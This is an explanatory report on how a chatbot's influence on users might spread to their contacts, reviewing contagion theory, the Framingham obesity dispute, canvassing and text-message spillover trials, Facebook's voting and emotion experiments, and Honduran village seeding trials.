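# How the influence of conversational AI spreads through users' social contacts

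## How influence passes from one person to another, and how it is measured

People use conversational AI systems, or chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language, to look things up, draft letters, talk through decisions and argue about politics. These conversations can change what a user thinks or does, and some of that change may reach the user's family, friends, colleagues and any online followers, even if they never use the chatbot themselves. Social scientists studied the same problem with newspapers, radio and door-to-door canvassers for decades before chatbots existed, and most of the concepts and methods come from that work.

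A chatbot's influence reaches the wider public in three steps: the chatbot affects a user, the user affects a contact, and the contact affects further contacts. A contact is a person (or an AI account) that the user talks with or whose posts the user sees. The direct effect is the change that a message or conversation causes in the person who received it. The spillover is the change it causes in people who did not receive it but know someone who did. An experiment that surveys users right after a chat measures only the direct effect. A large direct effect does not guarantee spillover, because users might find a chatbot convincing and never mention it to anybody.

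### The two-step flow

The idea that media influence travels through conversation goes back to a study of the 1940 US presidential campaign by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues. They found that other people influenced voters more than the press or radio did. In *His Master's Voice*, Katz (2022) recalled the subsequent suspicion that everyday "opinion leaders" followed political news more closely than the people they influenced. Lazarsfeld turned this into the hypothesis of the two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders and from them to less active people. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed the studies that followed and judged the hypothesis "largely corroborated and considerably refined". One refinement was that opinion leaders paid attention to the media but took their own views mainly from other people, so the flow often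 had more than two steps.

A chatbot user has roughly the same role that the opinion leader had with radio. Both leaders and followers could hear a radio broadcast, but a chat is private, so the user's contacts learn only what the user shares from it.

A conversational AI's influence can pass from a user to other people in several ways. The user may repeat an argument over dinner or post it online. The user may also act differently without saying anything, which sets an example and, if enough people do it, shows others what is normal. *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families* (Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues, 2017) describes three routes for voting: people conform to the norms of those around them, they trust information they can easily get from family and friends, and they go along for company. In a survey of more than 4,000 Danish voters,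 about 60 percent had gone to the polling station with another voter, and 81 percent of those had gone with a family member from the same home.

Influence may also change form as it spreads. Christakis and Fowler (2011), in *Social Contagion Theory*, give the example of a person who starts jogging and whose friend then takes up swimming or eats less. The friend has adopted the norm but not the behaviour, so a researcher who counted only joggers would find no spillover.

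### One persuaded friend or two

Social contagion is the spread of a behaviour, belief or emotion from one person to another through their contact. In a simple contagion, one exposure is enough, as when a person learns from a friend that a shop has closed. In a complex contagion, a person needs encouragement from several contacts. Centola and Macy (2007) give risky social movements, avant-garde fashions and unproven technologies as examples in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*. Several contacts can matter because a surprising claim sounds more credible from two people than from one, some innovations are useless until others have them, and whoever joins first risks looking odd. A person's adoption threshold is the share of their contacts who must adopt before they do.

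A small invented network shows the difference. Ten people, numbered 1 to 10, sit in a circle, and each talks regularly with the two nearest people on each side. Everyone has four contacts, so person 3 talks with persons 1, 2, 4 and 5. Everyone's threshold is one half, so a person takes up a new view only after two of their four contacts hold it.

Suppose a chatbot persuades person 1. Persons 2, 3, 9 and 10 now each have one persuaded contact out of four, which is too few to change their minds. Suppose instead that it persuades persons 1 and 2. Persons 3 and 10 each know both, so they adopt the view in the first round. Person 4 then has two persuaded contacts (2 and 3), as does person 9 (10 and 1), so they adopt it in the second. Persons 5 and 8 follow in the third round and persons 6 and 7 in the fourth, after which the whole circle holds the view.

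Whether a view spreads depends on where the persuaded people sit in the circle as well as how many there are. If the chatbot persuades persons 1 and 6, who sit opposite each other and share no contacts, everyone else has exactly one persuaded contact, so the view spreads no further. But news would spread from person 1 alone to the whole circle in three rounds.

Granovetter (1973) argued that whatever spreads will reach more people through weak ties than through strong ones, because close friends tend to know the same people. Centola and Macy found that this advantage can reverse for complex contagions. As thresholds rise, long ties between distant groups can slow the spread, which depends instead on the width of the bridge, meaning the number of overlapping ties that join the groups. In the same circle, a new friendship between persons 1 and 6 would carry news across at once. It would not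 help spread a view that needs half of a person's contacts, since person 6 would have only one persuaded contact out of five. *Complex contagions* (2022) describes how wide bridges can also form between people who live far apart, on sites such as Facebook. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) partly supports Granovetter's argument, showing that long ties speed the spread again if people occasionally adopt below their threshold.

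One user who comes away from a chatbot conversation with an unusual opinion may have no effect on a circle of sceptical friends. But a widely used chatbot can talk to several members of the same circle separately, and so persuade a second friend as well as the first. In groups that include AI agents, the agents' thresholds also affect whether an opinion spreads.

### Why likeness between friends proves little

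Friends resemble each other in weight, smoking, mood and politics. Contagion would produce that pattern, but so would homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected, and shared surroundings, which can change two friends in the same way at the same time, as when a fast-food restaurant opens near both their homes. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) illustrates homophily with two imaginary students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also change their weight. Anyone who knew only about their friendship and their weights would suspect that one had influenced the other. Similarly, two friends' opinions may shift together because both use the same chatbot.

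Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, give several reasons why two friends, Ian and Joey, might both jump off a bridge. Joey might have inspired Ian to jump, or infected him with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling. They might instead be friends because they both like jumping off bridges, because they met in a thrill-seekers' club, or because a hidden taste for thrills drew them both to roller-coasters. Or they might both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapsed in 1940. The difference matters in practice because restraining Joey keeps Ian safe only if there is some kind of contagion.

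A proof using two friends, Ian and Joey, shows that observation alone cannot separate influence from similarity. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of a hidden trait. Because people with similar traits become friends, Joey's trait is evidence of Ian's, which drives what Ian does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's later behaviour even if neither has ever influenced the other, and adjusting for Ian's own past behaviour does not remove the link. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the traits that drive either the behaviour or the friendship. Otherwise, any conclusion about influence depends on strong assumptions.

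The best-known dispute of this kind concerns "three degrees of influence". Christakis and Fowler reconstructed the ties among 12,067 people over 32 years using records from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running health study in Massachusetts. Its staff had recorded participants' relatives and friends to avoid losing touch with the participants. Christakis and Fowler kept the ties fixed, shuffled a trait such as obesity at random among the people thousands of times, and compared the results with the real network. In many cases, people in the real network resembled their friends, friends of friends, and friends of friends of friends more than chance would predict. They concede that this is evidence of clustering, that the phrase was "evocative, not definitive", and that the distance varies, from two degrees for divorce to four for drug use and sleep.

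Their case for influence rested on two further steps. To address homophily, they included the friend's earlier obesity in the statistical model. To address shared surroundings, they compared friendships by who had named whom, arguing that a new restaurant, for example, should affect both friends equally. A person's risk of obesity rose by 57 percent when a friend the person had named became obese, by 13 percent when only the friend had done the naming, and by 171 percent when each had named the other.

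The mathematician Russell Lyons criticized both steps in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis* (2010). The 95 percent confidence intervals were 6 to 123 for the 57 percent estimate and about −28 to 68 for the 13 percent estimate. Each estimate lies inside the other's interval, so chance could explain the gap. A real gap would not prove influence either. If everyone names the person most like themselves, people will resemble those they name more than those who name them, even without influence. The model's terms for a friend's present and past obesity had opposite signs and nearly cancelled, which is odd for a control for homophily. The analysis also generally included fewer than a quarter of named friends, so someone counted as a friend of a friend might have been a direct friend.

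Other critics applied the method to outcomes that should not spread. *A survey of statistical network models* (2009) reports that Cohen-Cole and Fletcher obtained "implausible" network effects for acne, headaches and height.

Christakis and Fowler answered most of these criticisms. They noted that the acne and headache results missed the usual standard of statistical significance and relied on teenagers' own reports, which their friends might well influence. The three kinds of friendship ranked in the same order across outcomes and in two data sets. Clustering reached as far in a school survey that let students name up to ten friends, a limit that nine in ten did not reach. They also cited a sensitivity analysis by VanderWeele, who asked how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the results away. The findings on obesity and smoking cessation held up reasonably well, those on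 happiness and loneliness less well, and those on height, acne and headaches not at all.

Friends who lived hundreds of miles apart resembled each other in weight as much as neighbouring friends did. Christakis and Fowler treat this as evidence against shared surroundings, and it does count against local causes such as a nearby restaurant. Lyons treats it as evidence for homophily, which it does not rule out. He accepts that the world may work as Christakis and Fowler describe but denies that their studies show it. The critics have the stronger argument on that point. Some influence between close friends is plausible, but the Framingham data cannot establish how large it is or whether it extends to three degrees of separation.

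Newer work still has difficulty separating influence from friend choice. *Peer influence decay and behavioral diffusion in adolescent networks* (Wang, Butts and colleagues, 2026) used data on 3,154 real students and their friendships at two schools to simulate how the effects of anti-smoking programmes spread up to three steps from one friend to the next. The result depends on how well the model had separated influence from friend choice before the programmes were simulated.

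### Measuring spillover by random assignment

Randomly choosing who receives a message ensures, as statistical adjustment cannot, that recipients' housemates do not differ beforehand, on average, from the housemates of everyone else. A later difference between the two groups of housemates is therefore spillover.

In the experiments reported in *Is Voting Contagious?* (2008), Nickerson sent canvassers to households with two registered voters in Denver and Minneapolis before the primaries of September 2002. Whoever opened the door heard either an appeal to vote or a pitch for recycling, and Nickerson then looked up whether the other resident had voted. The recycling pitch served as a placebo, which let him compare households where someone had answered the door. According to Wikisum's *Nickerson*, a set of graduate students' reading notes, the appeal to vote raised turnout by 9.8 percentage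 points among those who opened the door and by 6.0 points among their housemates, so about 60 percent of the effect passed from one to the other.

That is the second link, from recipient to contact, with a human canvasser in the chatbot's role. The ratio of the two effects measures contagion only if the message reached the housemate solely through the recipient. Bhatti and colleagues point out that a housemate may overhear the conversation at the door, which would make the ratio too high. They therefore sent text messages to young Danes' own phones. In a trial with nearly 48,000 young voters during the 2013 municipal elections, the messages raised turnout by 1.82 percentage points. Turnout among others in the household rose by 0.66 points, with a standard error of 0.61, and the estimated share passed on was 27 percent, give or take 23. In the 2014 European Parliament election, the direct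 effect was 0.63 points, the housemates' gain was 0.23, and the share was 39 percent, give or take 59. The best guess is that about a third of the effect spilled over, but the data are also compatible with zero. In the 2013 trial, turnout barely changed among parents who lived apart from their child (0.02 points) and rose by 0.97 points among parents in the same home, though that figure was also very uncertain.

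Researchers can also randomly assign whole groups, such as villages, schools or circles of friends. They treat only some members of the selected groups, then compare the untreated members with people in groups where nobody was treated. Facebook's 2010 voting experiment randomly assigned which users saw a message and looked for effects on their friends.

An ordinary trial, which compares treated people with untreated ones, can underestimate a campaign's effect in two ways. In an invented example, a campaign raises support for a policy from 40 to 50 percent among recipients and to 43 percent among their housemates. If the housemates serve as the control group, the trial measures an effect of 7 points when the direct effect is 10. If the controls are strangers, the trial measures the direct effect correctly but misses the 3-point rise among housemates. If the campaign instead lowered support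 among housemates, the first trial would overestimate the direct effect and the second would miss the backlash. By Nickerson's figures, the appeal brought out about 16 extra voters per 100 households, but a study of only the people who answered the door would have counted 10.

### The multiplier

Simple arithmetic extends the reasoning to further contacts. Suppose a user discusses a matter with *c* contacts, passes the chatbot's point on to each with probability *q*, and a fraction *r* of the effect survives the retelling. The summed effect on those contacts is then *m* = *c* × *q* × *r* times the direct effect. If they pass it on in the same way, their contacts add *m*², the next circle *m*³, and so on. When *m* is below 1 the series has a finite sum:

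total effect = direct effect × (1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + …) = direct effect ÷ (1 − *m*)

With the invented values *c* = 5, *q* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.3, *m* is 0.3 and the total effect is 1.43 times the direct effect. If the chatbot moves its user by 10 points, the user's contacts move by a combined 3 points, their contacts by a combined 0.9 and the next circle by 0.27. Adding every circle to the user's own 10 points gives about 14.3. Each of the user's contacts moves by only 0.6 of a point on average, and detecting an effect that small with the same confidence takes nearly 280 times as many people as detecting the direct effect. This is why trials as large as the Danish ones can be inconclusive.

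The result is also sensitive to *q*. Doubling *q* to 0.4 makes the total 2.5 times the direct effect, and tripling it to 0.6 makes the total ten times the direct effect. At *m* = 1 the sum has no limit. Of the three invented values, only *c* has much support. Christakis and Fowler report a survey in which Americans named an average of 4.4 people with whom they spent free time or discussed important matters.

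Murray-Watters, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decay of Impact with Network Distance in Linear Diffusion Processes*, work with the full version, in which people differ in their ties. A matrix *W*, a table of each person's immediate influence on every other, replaces *m*, giving the series *I* + *W* + *W*² + *W*³ + …, where *I* is the direct effect and each power of *W* collects all routes of that many steps. The series has a finite sum if the largest eigenvalue of *W*, a measure of how strongly the network as a whole amplifies influence, is below 1, and grows without limit if it is above 1. If everyone has *c* contacts and every tie carries *q* × *r*, this eigenvalue is exactly *m*. They also found that one person's total influence on another falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them, even though the number of possible routes grows with distance.

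The formula overestimates the total where circles of friends overlap. Granovetter observed that when someone tells a rumour to close friends and they do likewise, many people hear it a second and third time. The formula counts each hearing at full value, although nobody can be won over twice. Suppose each contact's five contacts include the original user and two people the user has already spoken to. Only two are new, so *m* drops to 0.12 after the first step and the total falls from 1.43 to 1.34. Saturation has a similar effect on a larger scale. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the gains levelled off once the programme covered 40 to 50 percent of its targets.

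Thresholds are a bigger problem for the multiplier, because the effects of persuading different people can no longer be added together. In the circle of ten, persuading one person produces one adopter in total, a multiplier of 1, while persuading two neighbours produces ten, a multiplier of 5.

Opposing messages can shrink *r* or turn it negative. If three of a user's five contacts would move by 0.3 of the direct effect when they heard the argument, and the other two would move equally far in the opposite direction, the average *r* is 0.06, and *m* falls from 0.3 to 0.06. People other than the user also influence these contacts. The students in the smoking simulations had friends who smoked and friends who did not, and both groups influenced them at the same time.

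## Facebook's 2010 voting message and the friends of those who saw it

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on about 61 million people. It showed a voting reminder to almost every adult American who logged in and withheld it from a small random group. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) compared the turnout of people who saw the reminder with that of people who did not, and then compared the turnout of the two groups' friends. The experiment therefore measured both the message's effect on recipients and the recipients' effect on their friends, though the message was a banner rather than a conversation with a chatbot.

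Facebook assigned users to three groups. About 60 million saw a "social message" above their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts. The message encouraged them to vote and included a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had pressed it, and profile pictures of up to six friends who had. Another 611,044 users saw an "informational message", which was the same but without the friends' pictures. The remaining 613,096, the control group, saw no message.

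Because pressing a button is easier than voting, Bond and colleagues also matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw the social message than in the control group (standard error 0.17). The informational message made no measurable difference (0.00 points, standard error 0.28). Adding the faces raised the share of users who pressed the button from 17.96 to 20.04 percent, about five times the increase in actual voting. A study that relied on users' reports would have greatly overestimated the effect on turnout.

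### From 0.39 points to 340,000 votes

An effect of 0.39 percentage points means one extra voter for every 256 people who saw the message. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) explain in *Social influence and political mobilization* how to turn such an effect into a national total. Multiplying 6.3 million matched users by 0.0039 gives about 24,600 extra voters. The voting records came from 13 states with about 40 percent of the country's registered voters, so dividing by 0.4 gives a national total of roughly 61,000, which Bond and colleagues report as 60,000. This method leaves out any extra votes from people whose names or birthdates did not match a record.

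For each close friend who received the social message, a user was also 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The average user had about ten close friends, which comes to about 353,000 votes when scaled up in the same way. The published estimate is 282,000, which corresponds to about eight close friends per person. Adding the direct effect to the published estimate gives about 340,000 votes, or 0.14 percent of the voting-age population. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes. But a reminder that reaches supporters of both parties may not change who wins.

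The message brought more than four friends to the polls for every recipient it brought there directly. One likely reason is that recipients who would have voted anyway could still influence their friends. About 12 million people pressed the button, 200 times as many as the message directly brought to the polls, and Facebook could then show their faces to their friends. The ratio of friends to recipients therefore reflects more than the multiplier, in which only people changed by the message pass the change on. Some of the spillover may have come through Facebook's display, without any conversation between friends.

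### Close friends and distant ones

The average user had 149 Facebook friends. To find the close ones, Bond and colleagues counted how often each pair interacted on the site and set an arbitrary cut-off, which left about ten close friends and 139 others. Jones, Settle and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring Tie Strength from Online Directed Behavior*, checked this method by asking Facebook users to name their closest friends in real life. Over the previous six months, users had written an average of 37.5 comments to a closest friend and 2.0 to another friend. A simple total of all interactions distinguished the two kinds of friend 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Public posts worked as well as private messages. However, the researchers could not link about half of the survey answers to an account, and they tested only the first friend each person named, so the study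 provides less evidence about the tenth-closest friend.

The effect on turnout was near zero among friends who rarely interacted, and exceeded what chance would produce only in the top two tenths of friends ranked by how often they interacted. But distant friends accounted for an estimated 886,000 extra button presses, compared with 559,000 from close friends. This fits the distinction between simple and complex contagion, since voting takes more effort than pressing a button. Close friends are also more likely to meet in person, where they can ask whether the other has voted or offer a lift. Bond and colleagues think face-to-face contact probably explains some of the effect, but they had no data on it.

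Distant friends may have affected turnout more than could be detected in the data. If each of a user's 139 distant friends raised the user's chance of voting by 0.01 points, the total would be 1.4 points, not far below the 1.8 points that close friends contributed. In the data on button presses, which covered 61 million users, chance alone could produce an apparent effect of about 0.01 points per distant friend. The turnout data covered only a tenth as many people, so a real effect of that size would have been indistinguishable from chance.

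### How certain the numbers are

The small control group limited how precisely the trial could estimate the message's direct effect. About 1 percent of users were in that group, which suggests only some 63,000 of the 6.3 million people with voting records. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points, or roughly 9,000 to 111,000 votes.

The effect on friends was also close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. Bond and colleagues kept the network and everyone's turnout fixed, repeatedly reassigned the messages at random on a computer, and recalculated the friend effect each time. In 95 percent of these reassignments, the effect fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points, so the observed 0.224 was only just outside the range. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, showed that this test is not generally valid.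 It assumes that the message affected nobody, including the people who received it, although the experiment had found a direct effect. In simple cases, a test meant to give a false alarm 5 percent of the time could give one up to 20 percent of the time. The criticism applies to the range that chance could produce. Random assignment still protects the estimate of 0.224 from bias.

The national total also depends on adding up effects the experiment could not observe together. Since 98 percent of users received the social message, the chance that all ten of someone's close friends missed it was about one in a hundred quadrillion. The comparison was mostly between people with ten friends who received the message and people with nine. Multiplying that small difference by the number of friends assumes that the first friend matters as much as the tenth. If the first matters more, the total is too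 low. If people need encouragement from several friends before they act, the total could be too high or too low.

### The 2012 replication

Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, when campaigns were spending more and fewer people were left to persuade to vote. It separately varied the banner and the News Feed posts reporting that a friend had voted. Some users in the banner group also got a phone notification, which drew younger people to the site, so comparing only users who logged in would have been unfair. Jones, Bond and colleagues instead analysed all 15 million users they could match to a voting record, including some who never saw a message.

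Turnout was 74.08 percent among users assigned to both treatments and 73.91 percent among those assigned to neither. The difference of 0.17 percentage points could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.40). Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 reduced some of the noise and gave an estimate of 0.24 points (0.03 to 0.44). This is reasonable but not strong evidence of a direct effect.

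In *Supporting Information for Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues describe a test that allows for direct effects by keeping the matched users' own treatments fixed and reshuffling only other people's. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020), a methods review, describes this as a correction of the 2010 analysis. Each close friend who was assigned the banner raised a user's likelihood of voting by 0.10 points, while 99 percent of the shuffles gave values between −0.09 and 0.07. Using a stricter definition that left about five close friends per person, Jones and colleagues estimated 90,000 extra votes from the direct effect and 180,000 through friends. The replication makes the existence of spillover more credible than the 2010 result did alone, but the estimate of 180,000 relies on the same assumption that friends' effects add up.

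Assigning friends to see the News Feed posts had almost no effect on a user's turnout (0.01 points). These posts lacked the voting button and the polling-place link, so people who saw only the posts could not announce their own vote as easily. Other differences between the banner and the posts might also explain the result.

### A knock at the door

Nickerson's canvassing experiment measured how much of the effect of a doorstep appeal to vote passed to the housemate of the person who answered the door. It is a useful comparison because it involved no social media platform.

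| Study | Direct effect (points) | Effect per contact (points) | Contact effect as a share of direct effect | Contacts counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikisum, on Nickerson's 2002 experiment | 9.8 | 6.0 | 61% | 1 housemate |
| Bond and colleagues, 2010 | 0.39 | 0.224 | 57% | about 10 close friends |
| Jones and colleagues, 2012 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 42% | about 5 close friends |

The doorstep appeal had a direct effect 25 times as large as the 2010 banner's, but the shares in the fourth column are similar. This similarity supports the Facebook figure less than it seems to, because people who live together should influence each other more than a user and their tenth-closest Facebook friend do. A share of 57 percent for each of ten friends therefore seems high. Facebook's display of friends' faces and chance may each explain part of it.

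Nickerson's estimate comes from a much smaller sample. *Voting Contagion Experiment Data*, inferference's documentation for a public copy of his data, lists 7,722 people, including some whom the canvassers did not contact. The canvassers also spoke to whoever came to the door, and that person may have more influence at home than the one who stayed inside. The later Danish text-message trials gave a smaller and very uncertain share.

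### The emotion experiment

In January 2012, Facebook tested whether friends' posts affect the emotions that users express. For one week it hid some emotional posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 people. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each had a control group, for which Facebook hid a similar number of posts at random. Software then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

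When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in users' own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When it hid negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Participants wrote about 200 words each during the week of the experiment, so the largest effect was about one fewer positive word that week for every five people.

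Kramer, Guillory and Hancock argued that even the smallest effect would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on a site of Facebook's size. As in the voting experiment, a small effect is multiplied across many users, but the total is harder to interpret. Extra votes are added to a single count and can decide an election, while slight changes in the wording of millions of separate posts may have no combined consequence. Counting words also cannot show whether people felt different or just matched the tone around them.

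The emotion experiment measured how friends' posts affected the user who saw them, but not whether the effect spread to that user's other friends. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) studied this next step by using rain as a natural experiment. Rain changed the emotional content of Facebook users' posts, and it also changed the posts of their friends in cities where it was not raining.

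Users learned of the emotion experiment more than two years after it took place, when the paper appeared in June 2014. Many objected that Facebook had manipulated their feeds without asking. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, replied that the company cared about its emotional effect on users and had wanted to check the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, according to The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014). The paper had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the study for its own purposes. Verma, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, defended the journal's decision to publish but expressed concern that Facebook might not have fully followed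 the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

The protest shows that people can object strongly to covert influence even when its measured effect is tiny. It doesn't show whether knowing about the manipulation would have changed the effect, because nobody knew at the time. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026), a study of voting reminders on social media, notes that no major platform is known to have admitted to a similar manipulation since, and suggests that the criticism may be the reason. Outside researchers are therefore less likely to learn about any that took place.

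### Voting compared with changing one's mind

Two findings from the voting experiments probably apply to chatbots. First, an effect too small for an ordinary experiment to detect can matter across millions of users. If about half of people vote, a trial would need roughly 260,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.39 percentage points. A chatbot experiment with a few thousand participants could easily miss an effect of that size. Second, influence on offline behaviour is easiest to detect between close friends, so researchers looking for spillover would do better to study a user's partner or best friend than their online followers.

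The size of the spillover is much less likely to carry over. Most people already approve of voting. In a survey cited by Jones, Bond and colleagues, 65.5 percent of respondents said they would feel bad if they could not vote in a general election for the House of Representatives, and 73 percent said the same about a presidential election. A friend who mentions having voted reminds them of something they already think they should do. A user who shares a new view on immigration after talking to a chatbot may meet disagreement, and could even make a friend more certain of the opposite view.

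Voting is also easier to make visible than a changed opinion, and Facebook gave users a button to tell friends they had voted. Chatbots usually do not show users which of their friends agree, and the version of Facebook's message without friends' faces had no measurable effect on turnout. A chatbot might still influence users without showing them their friends, because unlike a banner it can answer objections. But to pass on what a chatbot said, a user has to remember the argument and be willing to defend it, which is harder than telling a friend "I voted".

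## Using contacts on purpose: village seeding trials and an app that invited friends

Facebook could show its voting message to almost every adult American who logged in, but a health worker who walks from house to house has to choose whom to reach first and rely on those people to reach the rest. Seeding means choosing those first people so that an idea or behaviour spreads further. A company can also design its product to alert a user's friends when the user does something with it. The field experiments in this section tested both approaches, though none involved a chatbot. They measured how far an effect passed from one person to a contact, and sometimes to that contact's own contacts.

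### Why a random person's friend knows more people

The people with the most friends are the obvious ones to start with, but finding them means asking everyone in a community who their friends are. An easier method is to ask only a few people, picked at random, and start with one of the friends they name. This works because people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. The sociologist Scott Feld described this effect, known as the friendship paradox, in 1991.

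Suppose a village has five residents. Ana is friends with the other four, Ben and Carla are friends with each other, and David and Eva know only Ana. They have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 friends, an average of 2. A health worker who picks a resident at random has a one in five chance of picking Ana. If the health worker instead picks a random friend of a random resident, starting with David or Eva always leads to Ana, and starting with Ben or Carla leads to her half the time. Ana's chance of being picked rises to three in five, and the person picked has 3.1 friends on average.

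Lee and Jo (2026) explain in *Friendship paradoxes in networks* that Feld's own calculation counted each person once for every friendship they have. The resulting average equals the ordinary average plus the variance divided by the ordinary average, which in the hamlet is 2 + 1.2 ÷ 2 = 2.6. In a connected network, both versions exceed the ordinary average unless everyone has the same number of friends.

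The friendship paradox also holds in real communities. In 176 villages in rural Honduras, people had 6.89 friends on average, and those friends had 8.40. But Lee and Jo describe mobile phone records from a European country in which people had more contacts than the person they were in touch with most. The paradox in those records came from more distant friends, so a health worker who asked people only for their best friend might not reach someone better connected.

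### Vitamins and chlorine in 32 villages

Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, tested friend nomination in 32 isolated Honduran villages with 5,773 participants. They introduced two products, multivitamins and chlorine for purifying drinking water. For each product, they randomly assigned nine villages to each of three ways of choosing the first recipients, who made up 5 percent of participants. The recipients were random villagers, friends of random villagers, or the villagers whom others named most often as a contact.

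Each recipient got the product, instructions and four tickets to give to friends or relatives outside the household. They could exchange a ticket for the same product at a local shop for a small fee, and anyone who redeemed a ticket received four more to give away. One recipient could therefore lead to as many as 20 redemptions.

| First recipients | How often others named them, relative to random villagers | Vitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
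|---|---|---|---|
| Random villagers | 1.0 | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Friends of random villagers | 1.4 | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Most-named villagers | 2.2 | 61.0% | 55.9% |

Choosing the first villagers by friend nomination raised vitamin redemptions by 8.1 percentage points over choosing them at random. Starting with the best-connected villagers did worse than random choice, even though finding them required mapping the whole network. Kim and colleagues suggest that popular people tend to be friends with each other, so their tickets circulated in the middle of the village's social network and did not reach its edges.

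The method of choosing people made no detectable difference for chlorine. Villagers knew chlorine mainly as a laundry product, and purifying water with it takes several steps, whereas vitamins are easy to take and most villagers already thought well of them. Kim and colleagues propose that chlorine was a complex contagion. This is plausible, but they suggested it after seeing the result, and the products also differed in cost and availability.

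The vitamin result is less certain than it looks in the table. The main comparison treats thousands of tickets as independent, although the trial randomised whole villages, and one enthusiastic shopkeeper could have affected every ticket in a village. In a model that allowed for differences between villages, friend nomination sped up redemption of the first tickets by a factor of 1.65 (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.47). For the tickets that those redeemers passed on, the factor was 1.15, which could easily be chance. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that well-chosen people influence their own contacts, but it provides little evidence about whether those contacts go on to influence others.

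Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence "Paradox"*, reanalysed the data from this trial to find out when well-connected people make good starting points. They argue that targeting such people works less well the more a network's ties concentrate on a few members. The less popular members then have few ties to each other, so they cannot supply the repeated encouragement that people need to adopt a demanding behaviour. The analysis of the villages and a set of simulations both supported this. They also cite earlier findings that central people are often slow to adopt anything new, so winning them over takes more effort.

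### Health counselling in 176 villages

A much larger Honduran trial varied both how many households received help and how the researchers chose them. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, enrolled 24,702 people in 176 villages. Community health workers visited the chosen households every month for 22 months to teach them about the health of mothers and young children. The lessons included prenatal care, breastfeeding, handwashing, treating diarrhoea with zinc, family planning and the father's part in child care. The share of households visited ranged from none to all, depending on the village. About two years after the first survey, the researchers measured 117 outcomes covering knowledge, attitudes and practices among all participants, including those in households that were not visited.

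The counselling clearly changed only 33 of the 117 outcomes among the people who received it. One of the larger changes was in how many people knew the importance of feeding babies only breast milk for six months. The share was 29.5 percent in villages without visits and 50.7 percent in villages where every household was on the list.

Airoldi and Christakis compared random choice with friend nomination by estimating what share of a village's households a programme had to visit before the village's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of villages where it visited everyone. For the belief that fathers should come along to prenatal appointments, the share was 39 percent with random choice and 32 percent with friend nomination. Friend nomination required a smaller share for 34 of the 117 outcomes, by an average of 7.4 percentage points.

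This measure makes both methods look better than they are. Two results can be statistically indistinguishable without being equal, and noisy data make this more likely. Visiting a few households will also match visiting all of them if the counselling changes nothing. The counselling had clearly changed only 12 of the 34 outcomes, so the other 22 are hard to interpret. The 12 are better evidence, and their average saving was 12.3 points. But when Airoldi and Christakis looked only at households that had received no visits, the average saving across 113 outcomes was 1.5 points. Friend nomination seems to help, but people who could be reached only through spillover benefited little.

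Of the 44 practices the trial measured, 11 showed spillover to households directly tied to a visited one, and 10 showed spillover to households further away. Random assignment makes this much better evidence than the Framingham data that an effect can reach a friend's friend, though this happened for only a minority of practices and after nearly two years of monthly visits. Knowledge spread more readily than practices, and things that people found easy to adopt also spread more easily to others.

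Trials elsewhere have mostly favoured choosing people through their contacts. In a Mumbai trial reported by Lee and Jo, researchers promoted iron-fortified salt to a fifth of the women in each building. About 21 percent of women bought the salt when the researchers approached friends of random women, compared with 13 percent when they approached random women and 7 percent when they approached nobody. In the Indian state of Haryana, villagers named people who were good at spreading news. Giving those people information about immunisation led to 21 percent more vaccinated children than giving it to the heads of random households. But in a simulation based on the friendships and drinking habits of 4,819 American students, having students bring friends along to an alcohol programme worked no better than choosing participants at random.

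### Choosing the best group to start with

Friend nomination is a rule of thumb. Computer scientists have asked whom it would be best to choose if the whole network were known. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) named this the influence maximisation problem in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*. Given a network and enough money to win over *k* people, the task is to find the *k* people who will lead to the most adopters in the end.

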